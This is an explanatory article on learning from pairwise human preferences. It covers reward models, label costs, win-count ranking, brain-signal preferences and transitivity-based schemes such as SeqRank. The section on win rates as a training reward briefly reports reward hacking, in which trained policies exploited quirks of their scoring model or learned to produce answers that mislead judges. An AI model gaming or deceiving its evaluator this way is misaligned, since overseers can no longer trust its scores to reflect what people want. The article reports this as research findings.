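# Learning preferences over sets of trajectories from few pairwise human comparisons

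## The problem: many trajectories, few human judgements

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent from a person's choices between recorded behaviours. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for picking actions) to maximise the total of those numbers. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want.

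A person who cannot write a reward function can often still tell which of two attempts is better. But a simulated agent may go through thousands of hours of experience, of which a person can watch only an hour or two, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of recordings. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to infer an ordering of many behaviours, or of whole sets of them, from a few comparisons. The person never stated most of the preferences in such an ordering, so it matters how often they match what the person would have said.

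### What people compare, and why they compare

A trajectory is a recorded sequence of an agent's states and actions. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the joint angles of a robot or the picture on a game screen, and an action is what the agent did at that moment. A segment is a short piece of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory or segment is the sum of its rewards.

Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) attribute this partly to memory. Someone who gives scores has to keep an absolute scale in mind, and that scale shifts over time, so a seven out of ten may mean something different by the end of a session. People don't need a scale to compare two clips side by side.

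Comparisons also have a technical advantage unrelated to human memory. When Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on the true total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons, the robots did much worse, probably because rewards vary so widely in size. On Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

Comparing is also faster than rating for some material, but not all. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 10.7 seconds per painting when they compared and 27.3 when they rated. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference for captions, where reading takes up much of the time either way. For agents, the fairer test is how well each method does with the same amount of human time. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026)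 compared preferences with sparse labels, which take less human time per query. After 20 minutes of human time, every preference method still did much better than the method that used sparse labels.

Clip length is a compromise because people have trouble judging long trajectories reliably, but with very short clips they spend most of their time working out what is going on. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame, and they chose clips of one to two seconds.

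### From comparisons to a reward model

Their training procedure is still the standard one. It has four steps:

1. The current policy acts in its environment and produces trajectories, from which the program draws pairs of segments.
2. A person watches the two segments of a pair and gives a label, one answer to one comparison question. The person may prefer the first segment, prefer the second, call them equally good or decline to compare them, in which case the program drops the pair.
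3. The program fits a reward model to the labels: a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a number to each state and action.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can.

The improved policy then produces new trajectories, and the cycle repeats. In the 2017 system, all the steps ran at the same time. The repetition matters because a reward model trained only on early behaviour can be badly wrong about later behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues collected all labels at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. In an offline variant, the trajectories come from a fixed collection and the agent cannot try anything new. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) work in that setting in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement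 Learning*, and point out that choosing what to ask is more important there.

The third step needs a link between numbers and choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Take two segments σ₁ and σ₂, and let r(s, a) be the reward that the model assigns to action a in state s. The predicted return G(σ) is the sum of r(s, a) over all steps of σ. The probability that the person prefers σ₁ is then

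P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp G(σ₁) / [exp G(σ₁) + exp G(σ₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)))]

where ≻ stands for "preferred to" and exp is the exponential function. Only the lead of one return over the other counts. With no lead the probability is one half, with a lead of 1 it is 0.73, with a lead of 2 it is 0.88, and with a lead of 4 it is 0.98. Chess players will recognise the principle from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game.

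To fit r, the program minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set D of labelled pairs:

L(r) = − Σ [ y · log P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) + (1 − y) · log P(σ₂ ≻ σ₁) ]

The sum Σ runs over D, log is the natural logarithm, and the label y is 1 if the person preferred σ₁, 0 if the person preferred σ₂, and ½ for a tie. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.73 that the person prefers σ₁. The pair then adds 0.31 to the loss if the person chose σ₁ and 1.31 if the person chose σ₂. Minimising the total loss pushes up the returns of preferred segments relative to the returns of the segments they were compared with.

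Two refinements are common. Bewley and colleagues divide the lead by a temperature, a positive constant that sets how quickly the choice becomes nearly certain as the lead grows. Christiano and colleagues assume that the person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even on obvious pairs and the plain formula gives those mistakes almost no probability.

The labels don't determine the rewards uniquely. If both segments are equally long, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any prediction. Each label also applies to whole segments, so it doesn't show which steps made one better. For example, three steps worth 1, 1 and 1 have the same return as three steps worth 3, 0 and 0. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) show in *PAWS* that this ambiguity harms training. They fitted a model of the same general form to 500 comparisons for each of ten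 simulated robot-arm tasks. Policies trained on its values for whole segments succeeded 78 per cent of the time, compared with 63 to 67 per cent for policies trained on its values for single steps.

### What the labels cost

Among n trajectories there are n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, since each trajectory can be paired with n − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. The running example has nine trajectories, t1 to t9, with hidden returns of 1 to 9, so t9 is the best and t1 the worst. They form 36 pairs. A person who always prefers the higher return would judge all 36 correctly, while a person who behaves as the Bradley–Terry model predicts would get about 3.4 wrong on average, with roughly two of those errors on neighbours such as t5 and t6.

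Thirty-six questions are easy to answer, but the number of pairs grows quickly as trajectories are added. In the best-known early demonstration, from 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. This took 900 queries and less than an hour of labelling, which the researchers did themselves. Those queries can have shown at most 1,800 different clips, which form about 1.6 million pairs. Asking about every pair would take about 1,800 hours at four seconds an answer, the middle of the range for the contractors who labelled the group's other tasks. Of those tasks, the robot locomotion ones used 700 human labels each and the Atari games 5,500, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

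Recent label budgets are no larger. Taranovic and colleagues had ten people label 50 pairs each on two robot tasks. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, had one expert judge 148 pairs of clips of a simulated moon landing. Where it is possible to collect ten times as many labels, they help a great deal. With simulated labels, the average success rate of the method in *PAWS* rose from 51 per cent at 50 comparisons to 78 per cent at 500.

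Human judgements are even harder to collect for complicated scenes because each comparison takes longer. In a small study for *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models* (2025), participants ranked pairs of traffic simulations by realism. The average time per pair rose from 0.7 to 42.1 seconds as the researchers added vehicles and other road users. From this, they made a rough estimate that one person would need about 633 days to label their full set of preferences by hand. They took their preferences from existing recordings of traffic instead. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses language models to score the trajectories, and two human annotators check only a subset of the resulting pairs.

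Even well-chosen questions can reduce the number of labels only so far. Bıyık (2022) observes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that each comparison carries only a small amount of information. An answer with two options can at best halve the possibilities. Nine trajectories can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and 18 such answers can distinguish at most 262,144 cases, so no method can guarantee the full order of t1 to t9 from fewer than 19 labels. Even 19 is only possible under transitivity, the assumption that whoever prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Without it, no answer can be inferred from the others, so a person has to judge all 36 pairs.

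After 19 labels, the other 17 preferences are derived pairs, which are preferences between two trajectories that a method infers from other labels without asking the person. For 100 trajectories, the same calculation gives at least 525 labels for 4,950 pairs. A budget of 50 labels is therefore too small to determine the order by logic alone. The reward model has to fill the gaps by generalising from similar states and actions, which is a second kind of inference and can fail in different ways.

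### Ordering trajectories and ordering sets

"Preferences over sets of trajectories" can mean an ordering of the trajectories within a set or an ordering of the sets themselves. The simplest way to order trajectories within a set is to count how many comparisons each has won. Other methods sort by transitivity or fit a reward model. Ordering sets is useful when, for example, someone has a handful of trajectories from each of two policies and wants to know which policy behaves better.

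*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, separates the two uses. In the training loop above, people compare segments so that a program can fit a reward model. In RoboArena, an evaluation project, people compare the performances of fixed policies, and their answers are used to rank those policies without any training. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) gives an example of the second use. An evaluator watches two videos, each of a different policy attempting the same task from the same starting position, without knowing which policy is which, and says which did better overall or calls a tie. The evaluator has seen only one trajectory from each policy, but the answer counts as evidence about everything the two policies might do.

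Even a complete and correct ordering of the nine trajectories does not determine how to rank sets of them. For example, the set {t1, t9} contains both the best trajectory and the worst, and its average return is higher than that of {t4, t5}, 5 against 4.5. But of the four pairs that take one member from each set, each set wins two. Anyone who ranks the sets has to decide which of these facts matters. A person can also be asked to compare two groups directly, and *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that this can yield more preferences in the same time.

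### Three measures

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced feedback efficiency, the number of preference pairs available for training divided by the number of labels given. Choi and colleagues added sample diversity, the number of distinct trajectories the person saw divided by the number of labels. If every question uses two new trajectories, the efficiency is 1 and the diversity is 2. For example, four labels on t1–t2, t3–t4, t5–t6 and t7–t8 give four pairs and cover eight trajectories, but they don't determine whether t1 beats t8. Asking all 36 questions about nine trajectories also has an efficiency of 1, but a diversity of only 0.25. A method that recovered the whole order from 19 labels would reach an efficiency of 1.89 and a diversity of 0.47.

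Neither number depends on whether the inferred preferences are right, so a program that filled them in at random would still have excellent feedback efficiency. We therefore need a third measure, faithfulness, which is how often an inferred preference agrees with what the person would say if asked about that pair directly. If the person contradicted 2 of the 17 inferred preferences in the example, faithfulness would be 15/17, or about 88 per cent.

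The closest thing in use is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues, which checks a reward function against a person's own answers. It is a form of Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for the agreement of two rankings:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

Here P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the person agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number that only the reward function ties, and Y the number that only the person ties. The result ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals twice the share of pairs on which they agree, minus 1, so agreement on 15 of 17 pairs gives 0.76.

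Faithfulness is hard to measure because someone has to ask the questions that the method was meant to avoid. A sample of them is enough, but it uses part of the same small budget. Agreement of 100 per cent is also not a reasonable target when people answer inconsistently. If the person answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, a method that correctly places t6 above t5 will still match a fresh answer on that pair only 73 per cent of the time.

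Most experiments avoid the issue by simulating the person. The main tests in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use a program that always prefers the trajectory with the higher summed reward, and Hwang and colleagues build their theory on the same kind of labeller. Because such a program's preferences are always transitive, every pair derived from its labels by transitivity is correct. These experiments can therefore show how much extra pairs help training, but not how faithfully those pairs would reflect a real person's preferences.

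Human preferences do not always match the return. In the user study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers labelled pairs of segments, with each segment's return displayed above the clip as a tiebreaker. For one kind of pair, most labellers still chose the segment with the lower return, because a movement that scores well can look clumsy. In the 2017 robot experiments, human labels were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as simulated ones, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a task with a four-legged walker, where human labels were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright.

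## Ranking trajectories by counting wins

Counting wins ranks trajectories in the way that a sports league ranks teams. The method needs no reward model and no information about the states and actions inside a trajectory. It has three steps:

1. A program draws pairs of trajectories at random, and a person says which member of each pair is better.
2. The program counts the comparisons that each trajectory has won.
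3. It sorts the trajectories by this win count, highest first.

If the person in the running example judged all 36 pairs and always preferred the higher return, t9 would win eight comparisons, t8 seven, and so on down to t1 with none, so the order would be exact. With fewer labels or occasional mistakes, the win count is only an estimate.

### Borda and Copeland scores

Let M_ij be the probability that the person prefers trajectory i to trajectory j. The Borda score of i is its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random. For n trajectories, it is

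τ_i = (1/n) Σ_j M_ij

The sum runs over all n trajectories, including i itself, with M_ii set to ½. This adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the order. The Copeland score of i is the number of opponents that i beats more than half the time.

Copeland and Borda scores can disagree. Suppose a person prefers a to b 51 per cent of the time, a to c 51 per cent of the time, and b to c every time. Trajectory a has the highest Copeland score because it beats both opponents by a majority. But its Borda score is only 0.51, compared with 0.66 for b, because b always beats c. Even a perfectly estimated Borda ranking would therefore put b first, although the person prefers a to b slightly more often than not.

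The names in the literature are confusing. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, call the three-step rule above "Copeland counting" and describe it as a special case of the Borda count. In the terms used here, it estimates the Borda score, because a trajectory gets credit for every comparison it wins, not for every opponent it beats by a majority. These two ways of giving credit coincide only when the person judges every pair exactly once.

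### How many comparisons the count needs

Shah and Wainwright asked when the count finds the best k of n items. In their setting there are r rounds, and in each round every pair has the same probability p of coming up for comparison. The difficulty depends on the gap Δ_k, which is the Borda score of the item in place k minus that of the item in place k + 1. They proved that if

Δ_k ≥ 8 √(log n / (npr))

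then the k items with the most wins are the true top k, except with a probability of at most 1/n¹⁴. Solving for the number of comparisons gives about 32 n log n / Δ_k². Half the gap therefore requires four times as many labels.

They also proved that if the gap is at most one seventh of the same square root, any method will get the top k wrong at least one time in seven for some preferences. This holds even if the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the method is designed to use that fact. Another method might therefore need fewer labels than counting wins by a constant factor, but the number it needs must grow at least as fast as n increases or the gap shrinks.

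That constant is large. Suppose the person in the running example answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and the aim is to find the top three. The Borda scores of t7 and t6 are 0.714 and 0.608, a gap of about 0.106. The condition requires about 50,000 comparisons, while the limit only rules out success with about 16 or fewer. Shah and Wainwright mention a weaker version, with 4 in place of 8, that allows an error probability of 1/n². For nine trajectories, this version requires about 12,600 comparisons to keep the error probability to at most 1 in 81. For this person, a normal approximation suggests that ten rounds through all 36 pairs, or 360 comparisons, would be about as accurate. The guarantee requires many more because it covers every pattern of preferences with the same gap and because its proof uses loose inequalities.

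Recovering the whole order is harder, because the Borda scores of every two neighbouring items must be far enough apart. If the person picks the better item with the same probability ½ + γ in every pair, neighbouring scores differ by only 2γ/n, and the number of comparisons needed grows as n³ log n / γ². There are only about n²/2 pairs, so the person would have to judge each pair many times.

Ranking by wins does not require the Bradley–Terry model. Each item meets every opponent equally often on average, so for any probabilities M_ij, its expected win count is a constant multiple of its Borda score plus another constant. The outcomes are independent, so with enough comparisons the actual counts stay close to their expected values, and sorting by wins gives the same order as sorting by Borda score. If the Bradley–Terry model does hold, the items with the highest Borda scores are also those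 with the highest returns.

Without such a model, though, it's less clear what the "true" order is. The guarantee concerns the Borda order. If preferences form a cycle, counting wins will still produce an order, but no order can agree with all of the preferences.

Shah and Wainwright compared counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm that fits Bradley–Terry scores, on simulated preferences among 500 items. When the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, both methods always found the top 125. They then added one item that always beat a quarter of the others and always lost to the rest. Counting still succeeded every time, but Spectral MLE no longer found the right set. Counting was also about 100,000 times faster. The simulations favoured counting in one respect, since every pair came up equally often, so no item could face easier opponents than another.

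The two methods were also compared on real answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers judged which of two pairs of cities was further apart, which piano key was higher, or which text had more spelling mistakes. Each task had 8 to 16 items and 184 to 408 comparisons, of which 17 to 40 per cent were wrong. Counting consistently made fewer errors in the top quarter of the items. Because these questions have correct answers, the experiment tests how well counting works when some comparisons are wrong, but doesn't show whether it captures someone's taste.

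### Ranking more than two at a time

A person who sees three or more trajectories can rank them all in one answer. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extends the guarantee to such answers. In each ranking of m items, the first-place item gets β₁ points, the second-place item gets β₂, and so on, with β₁ = 1 and no later place worth more than an earlier one. The program adds up each item's points and sorts the items by their totals. With two items per ranking and points of 1 and 0, an item's total is its ordinary win count.

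Their example has four items and five answers, each ranking three of the items: 2–1–3, 2–3–1, 3–2–4, 3–4–1 and 1–2–4. First, second and third place earn 1, ½ and 0 points, so items 1 to 4 get 1.5, 3, 2.5 and 0.5 points, and the final order is 2, 3, 1, 4. The choice of points can affect the result. If second place earns almost as many points as first, an item that is always second can overtake one that alternates between first and last.

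The condition for finding the top k has the same form as before:

Δ_k ≥ α √(log n / (rpρ))

Here ρ is the number of sets of m items that contain a given item, so rpρ is the average number of answers in which each item appears. A larger constant α makes the chance of error smaller. One answer about three trajectories adds three appearances instead of two, so for the same gap, triples need two thirds as many answers as pairs, although each answer takes the person longer.

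For ordinary pairs, Chen and colleagues also proved a tighter bound than Shah and Wainwright did. In the running example, if every pair comes up equally often, this bound reduces the number of comparisons needed for at most one error in 81 from about 12,600 to about 2,600.

### Easy and hard opponents

These guarantees rely on chance to give every trajectory similar opponents, which often doesn't happen with only a few labels. Suppose t5 has been compared only with t1 and t2, and t8 only with t7 and t9. The person always prefers the higher return, so t5 wins both of its comparisons and t8 wins one of two. Counting therefore ranks t5 above t8, although every label is correct and the person would choose t8 over t5. This kind of draw isn't rare. If each trajectory is compared with two random opponents, t5 has a 21 per cent chance of getting two weaker ones, and t8 has a 25 per cent chance of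 being compared with t9.

More random comparisons reduce the problem because the differences between opponents average out. A balanced design removes it by giving every trajectory the same opponents. The most thorough design is a round robin, which compares each trajectory with all the others but takes all 36 labels. Comparing every trajectory with the same few reference trajectories takes fewer labels. If t3 and t6 are the references, t8 beats both while t5 beats only t3, so t8 ranks higher. But t7, t8 and t9 all beat both references, so they tie.

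Another common remedy is to divide each trajectory's wins by its number of comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) does this when it picks the best of several attempts by an AI agent. It compares every candidate with a small set of "pivots", which would collect more wins than the rest simply because they are compared more often. Division corrects for this but not for the strength of the opponents. In the example, t5 would have a win rate of 100 per cent and t8 one of 50 per cent, so the order would still be wrong.

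A program can correct for the strength of opponents by fitting a Bradley–Terry score to each trajectory, so that a win over a highly rated opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. Bewley and colleagues do this as the first stage of their reward learning method. They ask the person to compare each new trajectory with several random earlier ones, so the number and quality of opponents vary during training. The program then minimises the usual cross-entropy loss, but with one free number g per trajectory in place of the return that a reward model would predict.

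Fitting only helps if the labels connect the trajectories. The four labels in the example form two separate groups, {t1, t2, t5} and {t7, t8, t9}. No label compares a trajectory in one group with a trajectory in the other, so the fit can't determine whether t8 is better than t5. A fifth label, t7 over t5, connects the groups. Any scores that agree with all five labels must satisfy g₉ > g₈ > g₇ > g₅, which puts t8 above t5. Counting wins still incorrectly ranks t5 above t8, because t5 has two wins and t8 has one.

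Even then, the program has to fit the scores closely enough. If it starts with all scores at zero, its first gradient descent step moves each score in proportion to wins minus losses. This is +1 for t5 and 0 for t8, which repeats the earlier mistake. A program that stops too early, or that heavily penalises large scores, can keep this mistake. Scores that agree with every label can also grow without limit, so Bewley and colleagues rescale them to a fixed spread. The fit also depends on the Bradley–Terry model, while Shah and Wainwright's counting rule does not. Counting is safer when the program can choose the pairs evenly, but a fitted score makes better use of lopsided pairs when the model is roughly right.

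### Counting uncertain answers from brain signals

So far every win has counted the same, but some answers are less certain than others. In *Learning User Preferences for Trajectories from Brain Signals*, Kolkhorst, Burgard and Tangermann (2019) tested a weighted count in an experiment where the uncertainty was large. They inferred people's preferences between robot movements from electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

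The analysis covers 11 participants, who each did 16 tasks of nine comparisons. At the start of a task, the participant saw a reference movement of a robot arm. In each comparison, they watched two videos of about five seconds and then read a statement, such as "Path 1 was better than path 2", which could be wrong. Two seconds later, they could press a button to agree with it. A classifier trained on the same person's brain signals predicted which movement they preferred. It was right 78 per cent of the time when it used the signals recorded during both the videos and the statement, compared with 92 per cent for the button presses.

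The researchers then ranked the movements in each task in three ways. The first was to count wins. The second weighted each win by the classifier's confidence, measured as the distance of its predicted probability from one half. A win predicted with a probability of 0.95 adds 0.45 to the count, and one predicted with a probability of 0.55 adds only 0.05. The third fitted a linear reward to 120 features of the movements, such as speed and distance from objects, without using win counts. Unlike a win count, this method can rank movements that the person has never seen.

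The table gives the average quality of each method's top choice, on a scale where 1 means the method always picked the available movement closest to the reference.

| Ranking method | Brain signals | Button presses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain win count | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Confidence-weighted win count | 0.82 | no confidences available |
| Linear reward on features | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Weighting made up for much of the noise in the brain signals, making the weighted count about as good as the plain count of button presses. Kolkhorst and colleagues suggest that when someone has no clear preference, their brain signals are ambiguous too, whereas with a button they have to choose arbitrarily. The feature-based method did best with button presses. With brain signals, it beat the plain count but not the weighted one, though the comparison with the weighted count is uneven because the feature-based method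 didn't use the confidences.

The researchers told participants to judge by similarity to the reference movement and measured success by geometric distance from it, so the experiment doesn't directly measure how well the rankings match personal taste. However, participants said the reference matched their own preference in 78 per cent of cases.

### Win rates as a training reward

Win counts can also serve as a reward for training. The current policy produces several outputs for the same task, a judge compares them, and each output's share of wins becomes its reward. This takes far more comparisons than a person could make, so the judge is normally a program. If the judge compares every pair of outputs, they all have nearly the same opponents, and the problem with t5 and t8 doesn't arise.

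In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to simulated robots. Their program keeps a queue of recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100. It compares each new trajectory with those in the queue, uses its win rate as the reward, and divides that reward equally among its steps. The new trajectory then replaces the oldest one. The queued trajectories improve along with the policy, so a win rate of 60 per cent reflects better behaviour late in training than early on.

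When the simulated judge always preferred the higher true return, this method matched or outperformed a reward model that the researchers updated throughout training. When they flipped some of the answers at random, it did about as well as the reward model on some tasks but noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors over many labels, whereas a win rate passes them straight to the policy. However, win rates can handle circular preferences. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, no reward function can agree with all three answers, and each option has the same Copeland score. A policy that trains against its own recent behaviour keeps moving towards whatever beats its current mixture. In tests with three options, its average behaviour came very close to the mixture that no alternative beats more than half the time.

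*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses win rates to train an image generator. It modifies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a scoring model gives similar images almost the same score, this division magnifies tiny differences, and the generator learns to exploit quirks of the scoring model. In the paper's experiments, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark or oversaturated. Replacing the scores with win rates among eight images per prompt raised the result on the paper's own benchmark from 61.30 before training to 69.46, compared with 63.62 for the best score-based training.

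Win rates alone don't solve the scaling problem, however. If a judge puts eight images in a strict order, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, even if the images are almost identical. The gain therefore depends on the order being more reliable than small differences in score. The judge that compared the images was a different model from the one that scored them, so some of the gain may come from a better judge.

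Language models seem to compare more reliably than they score in some settings. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two judges against the true reward, and comparison was more accurate than scoring for both. The stronger judge gave so many extreme scores that half of the relevant pairs were tied, while its rankings almost never produced ties. But a round robin can't make up for a judge whose comparisons are poor. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that separate scoring worked better when a judge had to choose the best of four answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, separate scores achieved 26.2 per cent on the study's measure of successful selection, while a full round robin achieved only 12.3 per cent and processed more than twice as much text. A smaller test with GPT-5 also favoured separate scores, by 79.8 to 68.6 per cent.

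Training on win rates doesn't reliably prevent a policy from exploiting its judge, either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained language models on their average win rate within a group. With a judge that didn't reason before answering, the policy learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. With a reasoning judge, the policy did well under a stronger judge used as the standard, but partly because it had learned to produce answers that mislead judges. So a high win rate can accurately reflect the judge's preferences but not a person's.

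The number of comparisons in a full round robin also grows quickly with the size of the group, from 28 for eight outputs to 120 for sixteen. *ArenaRL* (2026) uses a knockout tournament for the trajectories of AI agents instead. The program first compares each trajectory with a common reference to get a provisional order, and then pairs the strongest with the weakest. Without this seeding, t8 could lose to t9 in the first round and finish among the worst. The procedure takes 2(N − 1) comparisons for N trajectories, or 30 for sixteen. *ArenaFlow* (2026) turns the final places into evenly spaced rewards from 1 for the best trajectory to 0 for the worst. Extra comparisons may not be worth making anyway. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), judging outputs in threes instead of pairs helped on hard prompts but made little difference elsewhere.

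Some recent methods use comparisons only where a more dependable reward can't separate the outputs. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) holds a tournament only when an automatic checker gives every answer in a group the same result, since such a group would otherwise provide no training signal. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares the trajectories of programming agents only with others that had the same test result, so a failed attempt can't rank above a successful one. Its judge is the policy being trained rather than a person, and it rates each preference as slight, clear or strong.

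## Inferring unasked comparisons from chains and trees

A win count uses each label only once and infers no further pairs from it. SeqRank, a method built by Hwang and colleagues, collects comparisons that share trajectories, infers further pairs from them by transitivity, and trains the reward model on both the labeled and the inferred pairs.

### Choosing the next question

The program draws trajectories at random from the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past behaviour. The first question compares two of them. Every later question compares a new trajectory with one that the person has already seen, and SeqRank has two rules for choosing that one:

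- In the sequential scheme, each new trajectory meets the one drawn just before it, whether that one won or lost. The labels form a chain.
- In the root scheme, each new trajectory meets the best one so far. If the newcomer wins, it takes over as the best so far. The labels form a tree with the best trajectory at its root.

A chain or tree needs N + 1 trajectories for N labels, while separate pairs need 2N. The person has fewer clips to watch and remember, but the reward model gets less varied data, as sample diversity falls from 2 trajectories per label to just over 1.

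In a chain, derived pairs come from runs in which every new trajectory is better than the last, or every one is worse. A change of direction ends the run, because if a and c both beat b, we can't infer which of a and c is better. In a tree, derived pairs appear whenever a new trajectory beats the best so far, because it also ranks above everything below the old best.

The sequential scheme fixes its questions in advance, so the annotator can answer them in any order. In the root scheme, each question depends on the previous answer. Neither scheme can do much with existing separate comparisons. As *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, methods of this kind need to control what the annotator is asked.

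### Nine labels on ten segments

Hwang and colleagues illustrate the schemes with ten segments whose returns are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10, in that order. The person always prefers the segment with the higher return. Each segment has a different return, so its return can serve as its name. The table lists the nine labels in each scheme and the number of pairs that each label adds, including the labeled pair.

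| New segment | Sequential label | Pairs added | Root label | Pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 ≻ 2 | 1 | 5 ≻ 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 ≻ 1 | 1 | 5 ≻ 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 ≻ 1 | 1 | 8 ≻ 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 ≻ 6 | 1 | 8 ≻ 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 ≻ 4 | 2 | 8 ≻ 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 ≻ 3 | 3 | 8 ≻ 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 ≻ 3 | 1 | 8 ≻ 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 ≻ 7 | 2 | 9 ≻ 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 ≻ 9 | 3 | 10 ≻ 9 | 9 |
| Total | | 15 | | 26 |

In the sequential scheme, which builds a chain, the label 6 ≻ 4 combines with the earlier 8 ≻ 6 to give 8 ≻ 4, so it adds two pairs. In the root scheme, which builds a tree, 8 already ranks above the seven other segments when the label 9 ≻ 8 is added, so that label adds eight pairs. Feedback efficiency is 15/9, or 1.67, for the chain and 26/9, or 2.89, for the tree.

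Ten segments form 45 pairs. The chain leaves 30 of them undecided, including segments 10 and 8, so the best segment remains unknown. The tree always identifies the best segment but leaves 19 pairs undecided, such as segments 7 and 3, which both lost to 8.

### The average over random orders

The number of derived pairs depends heavily on the order in which the segments arrive. If each segment is better than the one before, nine labels give all 45 pairs in both schemes. At worst, the nine labels give no derived pairs. In the root scheme, this happens whenever the best segment comes first or second, which has a one in five chance if the order is random.

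The example suits the root scheme because the two best segments come last. Over all orders of ten segments, the scheme averages 14.1 pairs, and only about 2 per cent of orders give 26 or more. Hwang and colleagues prove that for M segments the average is

2 (M − Σ 1/n)

where the sum runs over n from 1 to M. For M = 3, it is easy to check by listing all six orders of the returns 1, 2 and 3. In the orders 1–2–3 and 2–1–3, the best segment arrives last and beats the winner of the first comparison, which gives three pairs. In the other four orders, the best segment arrives first or second, and there are only the two labelled pairs. The average is (2 × 3 + 4 × 2)/6 = 7/3. The formula also gives 2(3 − 1 − ½ − ⅓) = 7/3.

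The same reasoning works for any M. The segment in place n is the best so far with probability 1/n, and then it adds n − 1 pairs. Otherwise it adds one. On average, it therefore adds

(1/n)(n − 1) + (1 − 1/n) = 2 − 2/n

pairs, and summing this from n = 2 to M gives the formula. Dividing by the M − 1 labels gives an efficiency that approaches 2 as M grows. It is 1.57 for ten segments and 1.92 for a hundred.

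For the sequential scheme, Hwang and colleagues give a limit of 1/(e − 2), or about 1.392, where e is the base of natural logarithms. A direct count gives the exact limit, which is slightly higher at 2(e − 2), or about 1.437. Any k consecutive segments are in rising or falling order with probability 2/k!, in which case a label or transitivity orders the first and last. There are M − k + 1 sets of k consecutive segments, so the average number of pairs is the sum of 2(M − k + 1)/k! over k from 2 to M. For four segments this is 3.75, which matches a full list of the 24 orders, while the paper's recurrence gives 3.72. The recurrence treats the segments after each turn as if they were in a fresh random order, but a rising run tends to end on a high return, so the falling run after it tends to be longer. The correction is small, and the root scheme still produces more pairs on average for any M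 above three.

### What derived pairs cost

Derived pairs contain no new information about the person. Suppose the labels are a ≻ b and b ≻ c, and the program derives a ≻ c. Any reward model that fits both labels already predicts a higher return for a than for c, so the extra pair can only change how training weighs the labels. If all predicted returns start equal, the two labels raise the return for a and lower the return for c by the same amount, and their effects on b cancel. Adding a ≻ c doubles the effect on a and c.

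This is also why derived pairs are statistically dependent. The first two answers determine the third, so three such pairs provide less information than three separate answers. A wrong answer can also affect several pairs. If the person in the ten-segment example mistakenly prefers 3 to 8 in the root scheme, 3 becomes the best so far, and the program wrongly derives that 3 beats 4, 5 and 6. When 7 beats 3 in the next question, the program also wrongly derives that 7 beats 8. One wrong answer has produced four wrong derived pairs, yet feedback efficiency rises because the tree now yields 37 pairs instead of 26.

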